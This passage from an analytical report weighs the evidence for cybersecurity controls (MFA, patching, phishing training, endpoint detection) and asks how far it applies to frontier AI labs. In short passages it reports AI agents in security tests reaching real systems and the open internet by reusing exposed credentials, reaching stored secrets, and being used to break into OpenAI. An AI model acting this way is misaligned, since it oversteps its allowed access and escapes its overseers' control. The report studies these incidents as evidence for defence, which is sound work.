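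Another explanation, from Woods and Seymour, is that the broker's clients may be larger companies that face more capable attackers. An attacker who takes over an employee's phone number can receive the codes that MFA sends by text message. At Google, device-based MFA stopped 76% of targeted attacks, compared with 94% of phishing attacks. A control's effectiveness therefore depends on the class of attacker, and a single figure for "MFA" doesn't show this.

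Ransom payments show how strong confounding can be. Among ransomware victims, 69% of organisations with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. MFA does not restore locked files, so the organisations that had it were presumably better run in general and better able to recover.

### Untangling cause from effect

Competence makes controls look more useful than they are, but controls can also look less useful because companies that are often targeted or have just suffered a breach buy more security. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues tried to avoid these biases by using a compulsory government survey of Israeli businesses. Of the 2,500 firms surveyed, 2,020 answered, and the analysis covers the 993 that knew of a 2017 government cybersecurity directive.

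The survey listed 20 controls, six of them basic: a strong password policy, prompt updates, two-factor authentication, malware detection software, no unsupported software, and encryption. In a simple comparison that allowed for firm size and industry, firms with all six were about 10 percentage points *more* likely to have had an incident in the past year.

Gandal and colleagues then used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects incidents only by making some firms adopt more controls. This let them estimate the controls' effect using only the differences in adoption that the variable produces. Their variable was whether a firm said it had fully implemented the directive, which they took as a sign of vigilance before the year in question. Among otherwise similar firms, those that said they had were 15.4 percentage points more likely to have all six controls. The results imply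 that they were also about 5.8 points less likely to have had an incident. If the six controls account for that whole difference, having them lowers the chance of an incident by 5.8 divided by 0.154, or about 38 points.

The often-quoted fall from 80% to 42% is this model's estimate for the riskiest firms, which are large, have high revenue, sell online and use cloud services. The 38-point reduction is very uncertain, with a standard error of 22 points and a 95% range from a reduction of about 81 points to an increase of about 5. The survey also counted attempted attacks that a firm had to deal with, and only about a tenth of the affected firms reported any harm.

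The 38-point estimate rests on the assumption that vigilance works only through the controls, which seems doubtful. Firms with all six basic controls had 18 of the 20 on average, and the others had 13, so the estimate probably includes the effects of controls beyond the six. Even among firms that had all six, 47% of those that had implemented the directive reported an incident, against 65% of those that had not. Gandal and colleagues explain this by timing, since the second group may have bought its controls after an attack. But vigilant firms may also get more out of the same controls, in which case the method exaggerates what a careless firm would gain by buying them. Gandal and colleagues argue that their estimate is too low if anything, because some firms may have followed the directive only after an incident. The two errors would bias the estimate in opposite directions, and the survey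 data don't show which is larger. The survey is better evidence than the insurance ratios that basic security helps at all, but it doesn't show which of the six controls matters most.

The six controls resemble what governments call a baseline, a short list of basic measures that every organisation should adopt. Britain's baseline is Cyber Essentials, which companies need to win certain government contracts. In 2019, Such and colleagues assessed how well it would protect four invented companies. They drew 200 flaws at random from a list of ten thousand real ones and found that 137 could affect at least one of the companies. Cyber Essentials would fully or partly deal with 135 of those 137 flaws (98.5%).

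That result is much better than any study of real companies has found for a list of basic controls, and Woods and Seymour explain why it doesn't carry over to them. The exercise assumed that companies install fixes promptly, which many do not. It also drew flaws at random, whereas attackers choose the ones that give them the most access for the least effort. Only about 5% of known flaws are ever exploited. A company protected against 135 of 137 flaws could still lose its data through one of the other two, or through a phone call that deceives an employee.

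### A randomised test of phishing training

The surest way to remove confounding is to assign a control at random. Companies rarely do this with security controls, but phishing training is an exception. In a common form of this training, an employer sends staff fake phishing messages, and anyone who clicks the link sees a page of advice.

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues describe a randomised trial of phishing training they ran in 2023 with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. They randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. The trial lasted eight months and used ten different fake phishing messages. In four groups, employees who clicked saw training that was either general or about the message they had just fallen for, and was presented as either a plain page or an interactive exercise.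 Those in the control group saw an ordinary error page.

Phishing training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%. The wording of the message mattered far more, since some messages fooled 1–2% of recipients and others about 30%. How recently someone had completed the yearly security course made no significant difference.

The training had little chance to work. Only people who clicked saw it, a median of 10% per message, and more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. People who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click on a later message, but fewer than a quarter of trainees formally completed the material, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with. People who completed more of the plain pages clicked more later on. Lain and colleagues had also found no benefit, and some sign of harm, in a 15-month experiment with 14,000 employees.

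Studies without a control group can report much better results. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports that training reduced susceptibility to phishing by 52% in six to eight months. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to 2.8% in August and averaged 4.2% in the last quarter. But the choice of message can move the failure rate from 1% to 30%, so a fall of a few points might only mean that the later messages were easier to spot.

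Comparing trained with untrained staff doesn't solve the problem either, because the people who receive training are the ones who clicked. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined records of 17 campaigns and 19,341 university employees. Employees who clicked on one fake message clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for the rest. Most of that gap reflected lasting differences between people, but after adjusting for them, clicking and then seeing the advice still raised the chance of another click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. Advice pages that explained how attackers play on emotions, or that urged people to report suspicious messages, largely removed this effect.

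In the insurance data, yearly phishing tests had a ratio of 1.76, equivalent to 43% fewer claims. This isn't directly comparable with the trial's result, because the trial measured clicks rather than claims, and testing may have benefits that clicks don't capture, such as faster reporting. But it's hard to see how a measure that barely changes clicking could prevent 43% of claims. Most of the difference in claims is probably due to the kind of company that runs phishing tests. There is no similar trial for hardening, patching or privileged access management, so nobody knows how much to lower their ratios.

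### Having a control and running it well

By 2025, when the same broker published a new analysis, most of its clients had most of the controls. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that 91% had endpoint detection and response, software that watches computers for suspicious behaviour and can block it, up from 82% two years earlier. The share with a target date for fixing critical flaws had risen from 53% to 89%. Because nearly every company had these controls, asking whether it had them no longer separated safe companies from unsafe ones, so the analysts looked at how companies used them.

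According to Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), each additional 25% of computers covered by endpoint detection went with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. If that holds at every step, companies with full coverage would be about a third less likely to be breached than companies with none. Companies with phishing-resistant MFA were 9% less likely to be breached than those with weaker MFA. Companies that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to suffer a serious event. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that round-the-clock monitoring, automated patching and realistic training material also went with better results, and that the quality of training mattered more than its frequency.

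Rehearsing for a breach does little directly to prevent one. Marsh suggests that the exercises lead companies to improve the rest of their security. Companies that hold exercises may equally have been more careful already, in which case starting exercises would do little to prevent breaches.

The order of the controls also varies between years and between sources. Privileged access management came second in 2023 but was missing from the 2025 top five, which were hardening, endpoint detection, logging and monitoring, training, and response planning. *Cyber incident response planning a key control in reducing cyber risk* (Musselwhite, 2025) reported response planning as fourth, while Risk & Insurance put it first. A lab shouldn't let a difference of one or two places decide a purchase.

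Woods and Seymour had concluded earlier that how well an organisation implements a control matters more than whether it has one. Their two leading controls are consistent with this, since patch cadence measures how quickly administrators patch and hardening is the steady upkeep of settings. So are the separate MFA ratios and the 18-point difference among Israeli firms that had all six basic controls. But none of these comparisons measures quality and presence on the same scale, and good upkeep is tied even more closely to general competence than buying a control is. The 2025 analysis, as Insurance Portal quotes it, suggests only that quality "may be as important as the presence of controls themselves".

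This makes "endpoint detection" too vague for a buyer to score as a single option. A lab that already has the software on 75% of its machines should compare the cost of covering the rest with the cost of hiring someone to read the alerts at night.

Recent claims show why monitoring at night matters. The *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) from At-Bay, another cyber insurer, covers more than 100,000 policy years. In 2025 the criminal group Akira was behind more than 40% of the company's ransomware claims. It mostly attacked users of one brand of VPN device. Two-thirds of its attacks came at night or on weekends, and it sometimes encrypted files within minutes of getting in. Of its victims, 60% had a leading endpoint detection product, but the only ones that avoided full encryption also had specialists watching around the clock.

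Whether the 60% means the software failed depends on how many of the insurer's clients had it. If 80% did, companies with the software were less than half as likely to become victims as companies without it. The finding about round-the-clock monitoring would be more informative with a count of the monitored companies that Akira did encrypt. At-Bay also sells this kind of monitoring and advertises it throughout the report. Its argument is still plausible, because without such monitoring an overnight alert may go unseen until morning.

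Sellers' interests are a problem across this literature, and their figures can conflict. None of At-Bay's ransomware claims in 2025 began with an email, while Sophos (2026), a security company, attributes half of ransomware incidents to malicious email and phishing and recommends better email protection, which it sells. Their samples and definitions differ, so both may be reporting honestly, but a lab would buy different controls depending on which one it followed. Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) argues that more tools and spending have not made businesses safer, since businesses are twice as likely to have an incident as five years ago. This argument has the same flaw as the plain Israeli comparison, because spending and attacks can rise together even if the spending works. Coalition is also promoting its own combination of insurance and security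 services.

Industry wrote most of the studies that Woods and Seymour collected, yet the best-supported measures were configuring systems carefully and patching them promptly, which an IT team can do with free public guidance. Woods and Seymour find this somewhat reassuring, and compare it to a healthcare industry whose own studies recommend fresh air and exercise. However, none of the industry studies went through ordinary academic peer review, and many leave out details of their methods.

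### Losses and costs

Most of these studies count breaches, but expected loss also depends on the size of each loss, and including size can reverse a ranking. In At-Bay's 2025 claims, 52% of incidents began with email and cost $109,000 on average, while 24% began with remote access and cost $433,000 on average. Email therefore contributed about $57,000 to the average loss per incident and remote access about $104,000, so remote access caused nearly twice as much total loss as email with fewer than half as many incidents.

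Counting breaches also hides the value of controls that limit damage. The 2023 insurance analysis left out backups because they affect how bad an attack is more than how often one succeeds. In Coalition's 2025 data, the average ransomware loss fell by 19%, which Help Net Security links to companies restoring their files from backups. Attackers have adapted by stealing data as well as locking it, as they did in 70% of those claims, and backups can't undo the theft.

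A bigger gap is that hardly any of these studies measures what a control costs to buy and run. IBM has linked 26 factors to the cost of a data breach, but that measures the harm rather than the cost of preventing it. Ho and colleagues say that training takes considerable time and effort but don't put a price on it. Ranking controls by effectiveness therefore doesn't show which to buy first. If the ratios were purely causal, MFA would reduce claims by 31% and privileged access management by 66%, but MFA would still be the better first purchase if it cost less than about 47% as much.

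Adoption rates give a rough hint about cost. In 2021, only 24% of companies aimed to fix high-severity flaws within a week, although patching is standard advice and the fixes are often free. Companies still have to pay for staff time, testing, and downtime during updates. Since attackers exploit only about one known flaw in twenty, a company could in principle save most of that effort by fixing those flaws first. It can't know in advance exactly which flaws attackers will exploit, but the US government publishes a catalogue of those already in use. Working from such a list raises patching's score by lowering its cost, and a lab can estimate the saving from its own staff records without waiting for another breach study.

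## How far does that evidence apply to an AI lab?

The breach studies mostly cover ordinary businesses whose attackers wanted money. Before a frontier lab uses the ratios from these studies, it has to ask whether it faces similar attackers, whether an insurance claim resembles the loss it wants to prevent, whether anyone has measured the controls it is considering, and whether results from 2021 or even 2025 still hold.

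### Attackers who want money

A ransomware group can choose among thousands of victims. If one company has closed its remote desktop ports and another hasn't, the group attacks the second, and the first appears in the claims data as a success for hardening. Some of that success is just the attack moving to another company. A state that wants a particular model's weights has few other places to get them, so it is more likely to look for another way into the same lab. The lab should therefore expect less benefit from a control than the ratios suggest, even if the ratios show cause and effect.

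Woods and Seymour note that financial firms suffer many incidents even though they invest in the leading controls, because attackers target them more.

Public data also contain few of the attack methods that only states use. When RAND listed ways to steal model weights, it looked for a real attack to support each one. For a few of the most advanced methods, no public evidence existed, so it relied on the testimony of several experts.

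But states and criminals also have a lot in common. The FBI has warned that both use Artex, an AI hacking tool, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). A state also has no reason to use its best methods on a system that it can enter with a stolen password. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) says that security assessments reportedly placed both companies below RAND's third level, the level at which a lab can likely stop a crime syndicate. If that is right, both labs still need better defenses against criminals, the attackers that the claims data describe best.

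### A claim is not a copied model

A ransomware victim knows about the attack, because its files are locked and a note demands payment, and it has costs to claim for. Someone who copies model weights would want to keep the theft secret, and the lab's computers would go on working normally. Claims data therefore probably miss many thefts of this kind. Many of the academic studies have a different problem, because they count infected devices or network abuse, which may cause no loss.

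The ranking of controls can depend on which outcome a lab wants to prevent. An egress limit doesn't help a company whose files an attacker has locked, but it could stop a thief from copying terabytes of weights. Backups help a company recover locked files but don't prevent theft. Email is a less obvious case. At-Bay found in 2023 that 0.19% of firms running their own Microsoft email servers made a claim, compared with 0.07% of those using Google's cloud email. A lab's weights aren't stored in email, though its algorithmic insights may be. Large email providers are also targets themselves, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions an infiltration of Microsoft's own email systems.

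Two of a lab's four attack routes hardly appear in these studies. One is misuse by customers, which harms other people, and the other is a model acting beyond its bounds, which was barely a practical concern when most of the data were collected. The studies therefore contain no ratio for a safeguard classifier or an evaluation.

### The searchlight effect

The searchlight effect, the tendency to study what is easy to measure, comes from how researchers collect their data. External scans are accurate but cover only a small part of a company, mainly its web and mail servers. Questionnaires cover the whole company, but the answers take time to collect and may be wrong. All of Woods and Seymour's evidence on whether monitoring works came from questionnaires, and only two of their eighteen studies covered access management. They report no results for egress limits or requiring a second person's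 approval, which are among the main ways to protect model weights.

Woods and Seymour point out that the systems researchers can scan are also the ones attackers see first, so the bias is less serious than it sounds for outside intrusion. An insider is already past those systems, so the best-supported findings are nearly irrelevant to insider attacks.

A lab that scored only the controls with published ratios would in effect score every other control at zero. It would fund better scanning of its web servers every year and never fund two-person approval. For an unmeasured control, a rough estimate with a wide range is better than zero.

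### AI-enabled attacks in 2026

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software intended for authorised security tests that directs AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses. These tools are faster and search more thoroughly than people working without them, and they cost little to run. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker asked a model to find a way in without telling it how, and within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw.

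The insurance data in use today run to 2025 and all predate this rise. Even officials following events closely noticed it late. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were fixing record numbers of flaws but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the rise to September.

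The agency nevertheless thinks the old advice holds. None of the weaknesses were new, and it wrote that good practice could have prevented "nearly everything" it had seen. By good practice it means more than basic controls, since it includes "zero trust", in which a system checks every request, even one from inside the network. Accidents at the labs fit the same pattern. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

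"Nearly everything" is a judgement made after the fact, though, and like the Cyber Essentials exercise it assumes that organisations apply the advice fully and on time. It also covers only the attacks that someone noticed. The current tools are easy to detect, but the NCSC warns that later ones may be stealthier. A week later the agency issued a stronger warning. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours. The insurance studies compared companies that aimed to patch within a week with slower ones, so they don't measure the benefit of cutting that time from a week to a few hours.

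The same controls probably still work, but the size of their effects may have changed. Suppose a company has MFA on 95% of its accounts. An attacker who tries ten accounts at random has a 40% chance of finding at least one without it, and an AI agent that tries a hundred has a chance above 99%. Small gaps now matter more than they used to, which should widen the difference between full and partial coverage. The rule of thumb that attackers exploit only 5% of known flaws may also stop holding. It held while attackers had to save effort, and an agent that is cheap to run has less need to. A lab that fixes only the flaws on the government's list of those already being exploited is relying on this share staying low.

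Patching has also become more expensive. In November 2026, outages hit banks, airlines, technology companies and the US National Security Agency (NSA). *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and the companies saw no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. But the US director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on hurried patching. AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and some systems did not restart properly after the fixes. According to *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), a US senator's office also linked botched patches to that week's bank outages, although JPMorgan Chase spoke only of a software bug. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to fix flaws that an AI model had exposed, on top of 3,000 of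 its own staff.

Waiting to install a fix has also become riskier, because attackers use AI to work backwards from a published fix to the flaw it repairs. A lab can't avoid both dangers, but it can decide which one to accept on each system. On an internet-facing server, a few hours of downtime are usually better than a few days of exposure. On an isolated training cluster, where a bad update could halt thousands of chips, it makes more sense to test the fix first.

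### Which controls should still work?

For each control, a lab can ask how it prevents harm and whether that would still work against a different attacker. The hardest outside attacker to stop is a state that knows of a software flaw the maker hasn't discovered. The answers below are reasoned from how each control works, since no study has measured them.

| Control | Criminals | State with an unknown flaw | Insider |
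|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening | Yes | Yes, if the lab has removed the flawed software or closed the way to it | Partly: can block USB sticks and unapproved software |
| Patching | Yes, if quick | No: there is no fix to install yet | Little: stops staff from using known flaws to gain more access |
| MFA | Yes, against stolen passwords | Little: the flaw may bypass the login | Little: insiders have their own second factor |
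| Privileged access management | Yes: limits how far an intruder gets | Partly: fails if the flaw is in the access system itself | Yes, except against the administrators who run it |
| Monitoring | Yes, if someone responds in time | Partly: can catch odd behaviour without recognising the flaw | Partly: theft can look like normal work |
| Training | Little | Little | No, if the insider means harm |

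Patching loses the most value against a state attacker. It was the second-best predictor of claims, but it can't stop an attack through a flaw that nobody has fixed. It is still worth doing, because a lab that has fixed the known flaws forces the attacker to use an unknown one and risk revealing it each time. Hardening loses less value, because it removes programs that an attacker could otherwise exploit.

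Privileged access management is the only control on the list that should help substantially against insiders while also limiting outside attackers. That gives a lab good reason to buy it, but there are so few studies of it that the lab would have little idea how much risk it removes.

Training did little in the phishing trials, and a state can write more convincing messages than the trials used, so there is no reason to expect better results at a lab. The trials didn't test whether training makes researchers more careful about what they mention at conferences.

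### Why can't labs supply their own statistics?

No theft of a closed model's weights appears to have been publicly confirmed by early December 2026. In the year's best-known incidents, intruders took source code from Mistral, and outsiders used Anthropic's Mythos model without permission, partly through a contractor's access, as Fortune (2026) reported. Using a model is different from having a copy of its weights. The closest cases to weight theft are still the earlier leaks that RAND counted.

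A clean record over a short period proves little. Suppose five labs have each gone four years without a theft, which makes 20 lab-years. If the chance of theft is p per lab per year, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)²⁰. The highest p that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 14%

A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of lab-years, gives an upper bound of 15% a year on each lab's risk of theft. The record is therefore compatible with anything from almost no risk to one theft per lab every seven years. If the true risk were 1% a year, the chance of a record with no thefts would be 82%, and at 5% a year it would still be 36%. The five labs would need about 60 years without a theft to bring the upper bound down to 1%.

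This calculation assumes that the labs face similar, independent risks and that every theft becomes known. If only half the thefts became known, the upper bound would double to about 28%. A state that had copied a model would have good reason to keep quiet, and a lab that discovered the theft might also keep quiet. If one of the leaks RAND counted should be included as a theft in the 20 lab-years, the bound is about 22% even if every theft becomes known.

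Measuring the effect of a control is harder still. Suppose a control cuts the yearly chance of theft from 2% to 1%, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. The number of firms they need in each group, with and without the control, is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.02 and p₂ is 0.01, and 7.85 comes from the chosen error rates. The formula gives about 2,300 firms in each group, observed for a year. Five labs would need more than 900 years to produce that much data across both groups. An insurer with 100,000 policyholders can run such a comparison easily, which is why the evidence comes from insurers.

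By the same formula, a study of more frequent events needs far fewer cases. If an event happens 20% of the time without a control and 10% with it, researchers need only about 200 cases in each group. If the control cuts the rate from 50% to 25%, they need fewer than 60 in each. The cases can also be employees within a single organisation rather than firms, as in the trial at UC San Diego Health. A lab can therefore learn much more from frequent internal events than from thefts.

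### What can a lab use instead?

Data from other heavily targeted sectors come closest to ordinary breach statistics. There are enough banks to compare those that have a control with those that don't, and because all of them face determined attackers, the comparison is less distorted than one between banks and other firms. But most people who attack banks want money. Intelligence agencies face attackers more like the ones a lab fears, but they publish little. In November 2026 an anonymous source told the Associated Press that hackers had breached an unclassified CIA system without reaching any classified information. This is weak evidence for keeping the most valuable material on a separate system, because it is a single incident and the attacker is unknown.

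Incident reports describe how an attack unfolded and which control failed. They don't include the attacks that the same control stopped, and the company that suffered the incident often decides what to publish. The reports are more useful when several agree. In tests by more than one developer, models used exposed credentials to get into real systems, which is a stronger reason to search for forgotten passwords and keys than a single company's account would be.

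Near misses are more common than disasters, so a lab can count them. For example, IBTimes' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that the agents in the Hugging Face incident also reached hundreds of stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. Dividing four by 481 million would give a misleadingly low estimate of the risk, because most of the transcripts probably offered no comparable chance to get out. The more useful finding is that the same outside partner had built all four evaluations, so Anthropic knew whose work to check. A rising count of near misses can also result from better detection, so a lab should track how hard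 it searched along with what it found.

Red-team tests, in which a lab has people attack its systems to find weaknesses, are probably the most informative substitute. In September 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI and reached private code, according to IBTimes' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). A success like this proves that a particular attack works, which an insurance ratio can't do. A failed test proves much less, since the testers may have lacked time or skill.

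A lab can also run the same attack repeatedly with a control on and off, and measure how often it succeeds. Human testers remember what worked last time, which biases the comparison, but an AI agent can start each attempt with no memory of earlier ones. If the attack succeeded about 50% of the time without the control and 25% with it, a lab could detect the difference in little more than a hundred attempts. The result would apply to attackers about as capable as the agent, so a control that halves the agent's success rate might barely slow a state with a thousand specialists and several years to work on the attack.

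## What do experts put first where breach data are missing?

A lab can test some controls by attacking its own systems, but it has to rely on judgement for controls it hasn't built yet, such as a secure building. Gekker and colleagues turned expert judgement into a cost-effectiveness ranking for AI security.

### Where the scores come from

RAND and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI labs, ran the study. Their researchers invited 30 specialists to scoping interviews and spoke to five, which gave them a list of about 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 people (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven more experts, out of about 20 invited, rated the effort each project would take, including its complexity and the coordination it needs. Two researchers then searched public sources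 for existing work on each project, and counted only work large enough to make substantial progress.

The score combines the three inputs:

score = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Gekker and colleagues replaced the importance ratings 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging, to reflect how the scoring guide described each rating. They publish the importance and the final score, but not the effort ratings or the counts of existing work. Dividing importance by the final score gives the divisor used to calculate it, which is effort multiplied by existing efforts plus one.

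| Project | Importance | Divisor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online hub of AI security resources | 8.75 | 3.8 | 2.29 |
| Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 21 | 1.74 |
| Specifications for top-tier red-team tests | 18.00 | 14 | 1.27 |
| Incident response recommendations | 11.50 | 12 | 1.00 |
| Background checks with government support | 24.20 | 50 | 0.48 |
| National strategy to deter theft of AI | 46.89 | 260 | 0.18 |
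| Confidential computing | 42.73 | about 2,100 | 0.02 |

The hub comes first although its importance score is less than a quarter of the score for auditing protocols, because its divisor is less than a fifth as large. Across the twenty projects with published scores, importance varies by a factor of about five and the divisor by a factor of several hundred, so the order depends mostly on how easy a project is and how few others are working on it.

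### One vote and one search result

The remapping gives the top rating much more weight than the others. In a panel of twelve, one person who changes a rating from 3 to 4 raises the average by 0.75, while one who changes it from 4 to 5 raises it by 7.5. A project that two people rate 5 and ten rate 3 averages 17.5, so it ranks above a project that all twelve rate 4, which averages 10. The experts may have meant this, since one vital project can be worth more than several useful ones, but it makes the ranking depend on a few votes.

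The hub, ranked the most cost-effective project in AI security, is an extreme case because its place depends on one rating. Its published average and standard deviation are consistent with twelve votes: one 5, one 4, five 3s, four 2s and one 1. If the person who gave the 5 had given a 4, the hub's importance would have been 1.25 and its score 0.33, which is too low for the top eleven.

The hub ranks first because of the divisor, and the remapping narrowed its lead. The same kind of reconstruction gives plain averages of about 2.8 for the hub and 3.8 for auditing protocols. With those averages, the hub would lead by more, and auditing would drop from second place to below red-team specifications and incident response.

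The score is just as sensitive to the count of existing efforts when that count is low. If the researchers found no existing hub, finding one would have doubled the divisor and cut the hub's score to 1.15, putting it in third place. Deciding what counts takes judgement, and the proposal for the hub itself includes consolidating existing resources. The count also misses confidential work inside companies and governments, as Gekker and colleagues acknowledge. They say the count influenced the ranking less than the other two inputs, but nobody can check this without the separate figures.

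Dividing by the count can undervalue a crowded topic because it splits the topic's value equally among all efforts. Suppose each effort independently has a 20% chance of solving a problem. Four efforts together have a 59% chance, and a fifth raises it to 67%. The fifth therefore adds 8 percentage points, compared with 20 for the first. Dividing by the count would give the fifth effort one-fifth of the first's value, although it is worth about two-fifths.

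### The missing runner-up

The paper's summary table of the ten most cost-effective areas omits auditing protocols, which have the second-highest score, and lists background checks, which ranked eleventh, in last place. A note in the appendix acknowledges the omission and refers readers to a passage on how the team chose its areas. That passage explains why the team merged three overlapping projects on information sharing and then added background checks to restore the balance, but not why the table omits auditing protocols.

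An editing mistake seems the most likely explanation. A wish to list each area only once can't be the reason, because information sharing and a risk framework for AI agents appear in both the importance table and the cost-effectiveness table. The passage also places the agent framework in the top ten for importance and, a few lines later, eleventh. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* and the main text of the paper still include assessment protocols among the most cost-effective priorities. The appendix is the better source for the ranking.

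The omission is unlikely to be self-serving, since Irregular sells security audits. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, including two founders who own shares in it, and that Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. Irregular offers both auditing and red-team testing, the second and third projects on the full list. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes tools for overseeing AI agents, and the paper recommends several projects in that area.

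Independent reviewers with no financial interest in the recommendations examined the paper for RAND. They received the full disclosure and had to consider whether the interviews, workshop or scoring could systematically favour the conflicted authors. This is a stronger safeguard than disclosure alone, but it can't remove every influence. The people who write the first list of projects affect what a panel discusses, and reviewers can't see which projects a different team would have proposed.

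### What can one lab take from it?

The ranking covers what the whole field should do, and many of its projects are not things a lab can buy. The top ten includes a national deterrence strategy, which a lab can't adopt, and a shared glossary, which a lab would gain little from paying for. The scores also have no unit, so a score of 2.29 doesn't mean $2.29 of prevented loss per dollar. Effort in this ranking includes political coordination that a lab wouldn't have to do.

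The count of existing efforts can mislead a buyer. Researchers have good reason to avoid starting a project on a crowded topic, but a lab that wants to use the results benefits from earlier work, which leaves it with products to buy and people who know how to run them. Confidential computing, which protects data and models while a chip is processing them, has one of the lowest scores but the fourth-highest importance rating, and the experts agreed about it more closely than about any other published project. The lab should use the importance ratings as a list of options and work out the costs itself.

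A larger survey has a similar limit. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 experts to rate areas of AI safety and security research on how much solving each problem would reduce severe harm, and on whether $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. When the two average ratings are multiplied, forecasts of new capabilities rank first, followed by several kinds of evaluation. Access control had one of the highest ratings for reducing harm, 4.75 out of 5, but only 2.75 for progress, so it ranked 44th of 76 areas.

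This doesn't mean that a lab should postpone access control, because the experts were asked whether $10 million would advance the research, and a lab can restrict its staff's access today with existing tools. The results also rest on few ratings. Only 53 of the 515 people invited took part, each rated areas in their own field, and just four rated access control. The top-ranked area had three ratings for importance. O'Brien and colleagues call the results directional. Their panel did agree with Gekker and colleagues' panel that confidential computing is important but hard.

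### Practitioners and breach data

*Practitioners' Views on Cybersecurity Control Adoption and Effectiveness* (Axon, Erola and colleagues, 2021) reports how people who defend ordinary companies rate security controls, which is closer to the question a lab faces. It draws on a 2019 survey of 30 security professionals and interviews with seven. A majority rated every one of the 20 controls on a standard list effective or very effective, so the ratings are little help to a lab that can afford only five.

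Each expert on the panel could pick up to three controls as the most effective. Seven chose vulnerability assessment, seven chose control of administrator rights, and six chose incident response. No more than a quarter of the panel chose any one control. Opinions about the least effective controls were too divided to support a conclusion.

These choices partly match the breach data. Managing administrator rights and rehearsing incident response both did well in the insurance data, and vulnerability assessment finds the flaws that patching then fixes. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* reports that IBM's study of breach costs ranked response planning and testing third among 26 factors, but access management only twelfth. The practitioners also stressed how well a company runs a control, and one complained that "logs get logged but not looked into".

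The agreement between practitioners and industry standards is weaker evidence than it looks, because practitioners learn from standards and may have been repeating the advice they were trained on. Axon and colleagues found administrator rights and vulnerability assessment in all six standards they checked, and incident response in five. They took this as a sign that standards recommend what practitioners find effective.

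The survey and the measured outcomes disagree most clearly about training. Nineteen practitioners rated it effective and one ineffective, while the randomised trial at UC San Diego Health found almost no benefit from phishing training. The survey covered security skills and awareness in general, so the trial doesn't refute it, but for phishing the trial is much better evidence. The disagreement about hardening is milder. Hardening ranked first in the insurance data but wasn't among the survey's three most popular choices, although nobody surveyed called secure configuration of computers ineffective. The insurance ratio was based on a small and unusual group, so the practitioners may be closer to the truth about hardening's relative value.

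Practitioners may also judge a control by how easy it is to implement. One noticed that the controls they had rated most effective were the easier ones to implement. Across the survey, though, respondents showed a slight tendency to rate controls higher if they thought companies rarely used them. Axon and colleagues suggest that a control may look better to people who have not seen it fail. A lab should allow for this possibility when it ranks new protections for model weights, because few people have run them.

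Patching and hardening are missing from Gekker and colleagues' published top tens because the panel was asked what the field should develop next, and methods for patching already exist. A lab that used the ranking to choose its controls would skip the measures with the best evidence.

### Asking better questions

A lab needs experts to give probabilities rather than ratings, because a rating of 4 out of 5 can't go into the formula for expected loss, and no later event could show that it was wrong. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) show how to ask for probabilities. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to estimate how AI would change a ransomware attack by a criminal group. For each part of the attack, the experts gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence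 that the true value lay in that range. They wrote down their reasons, discussed them in a workshop, and then estimated again.

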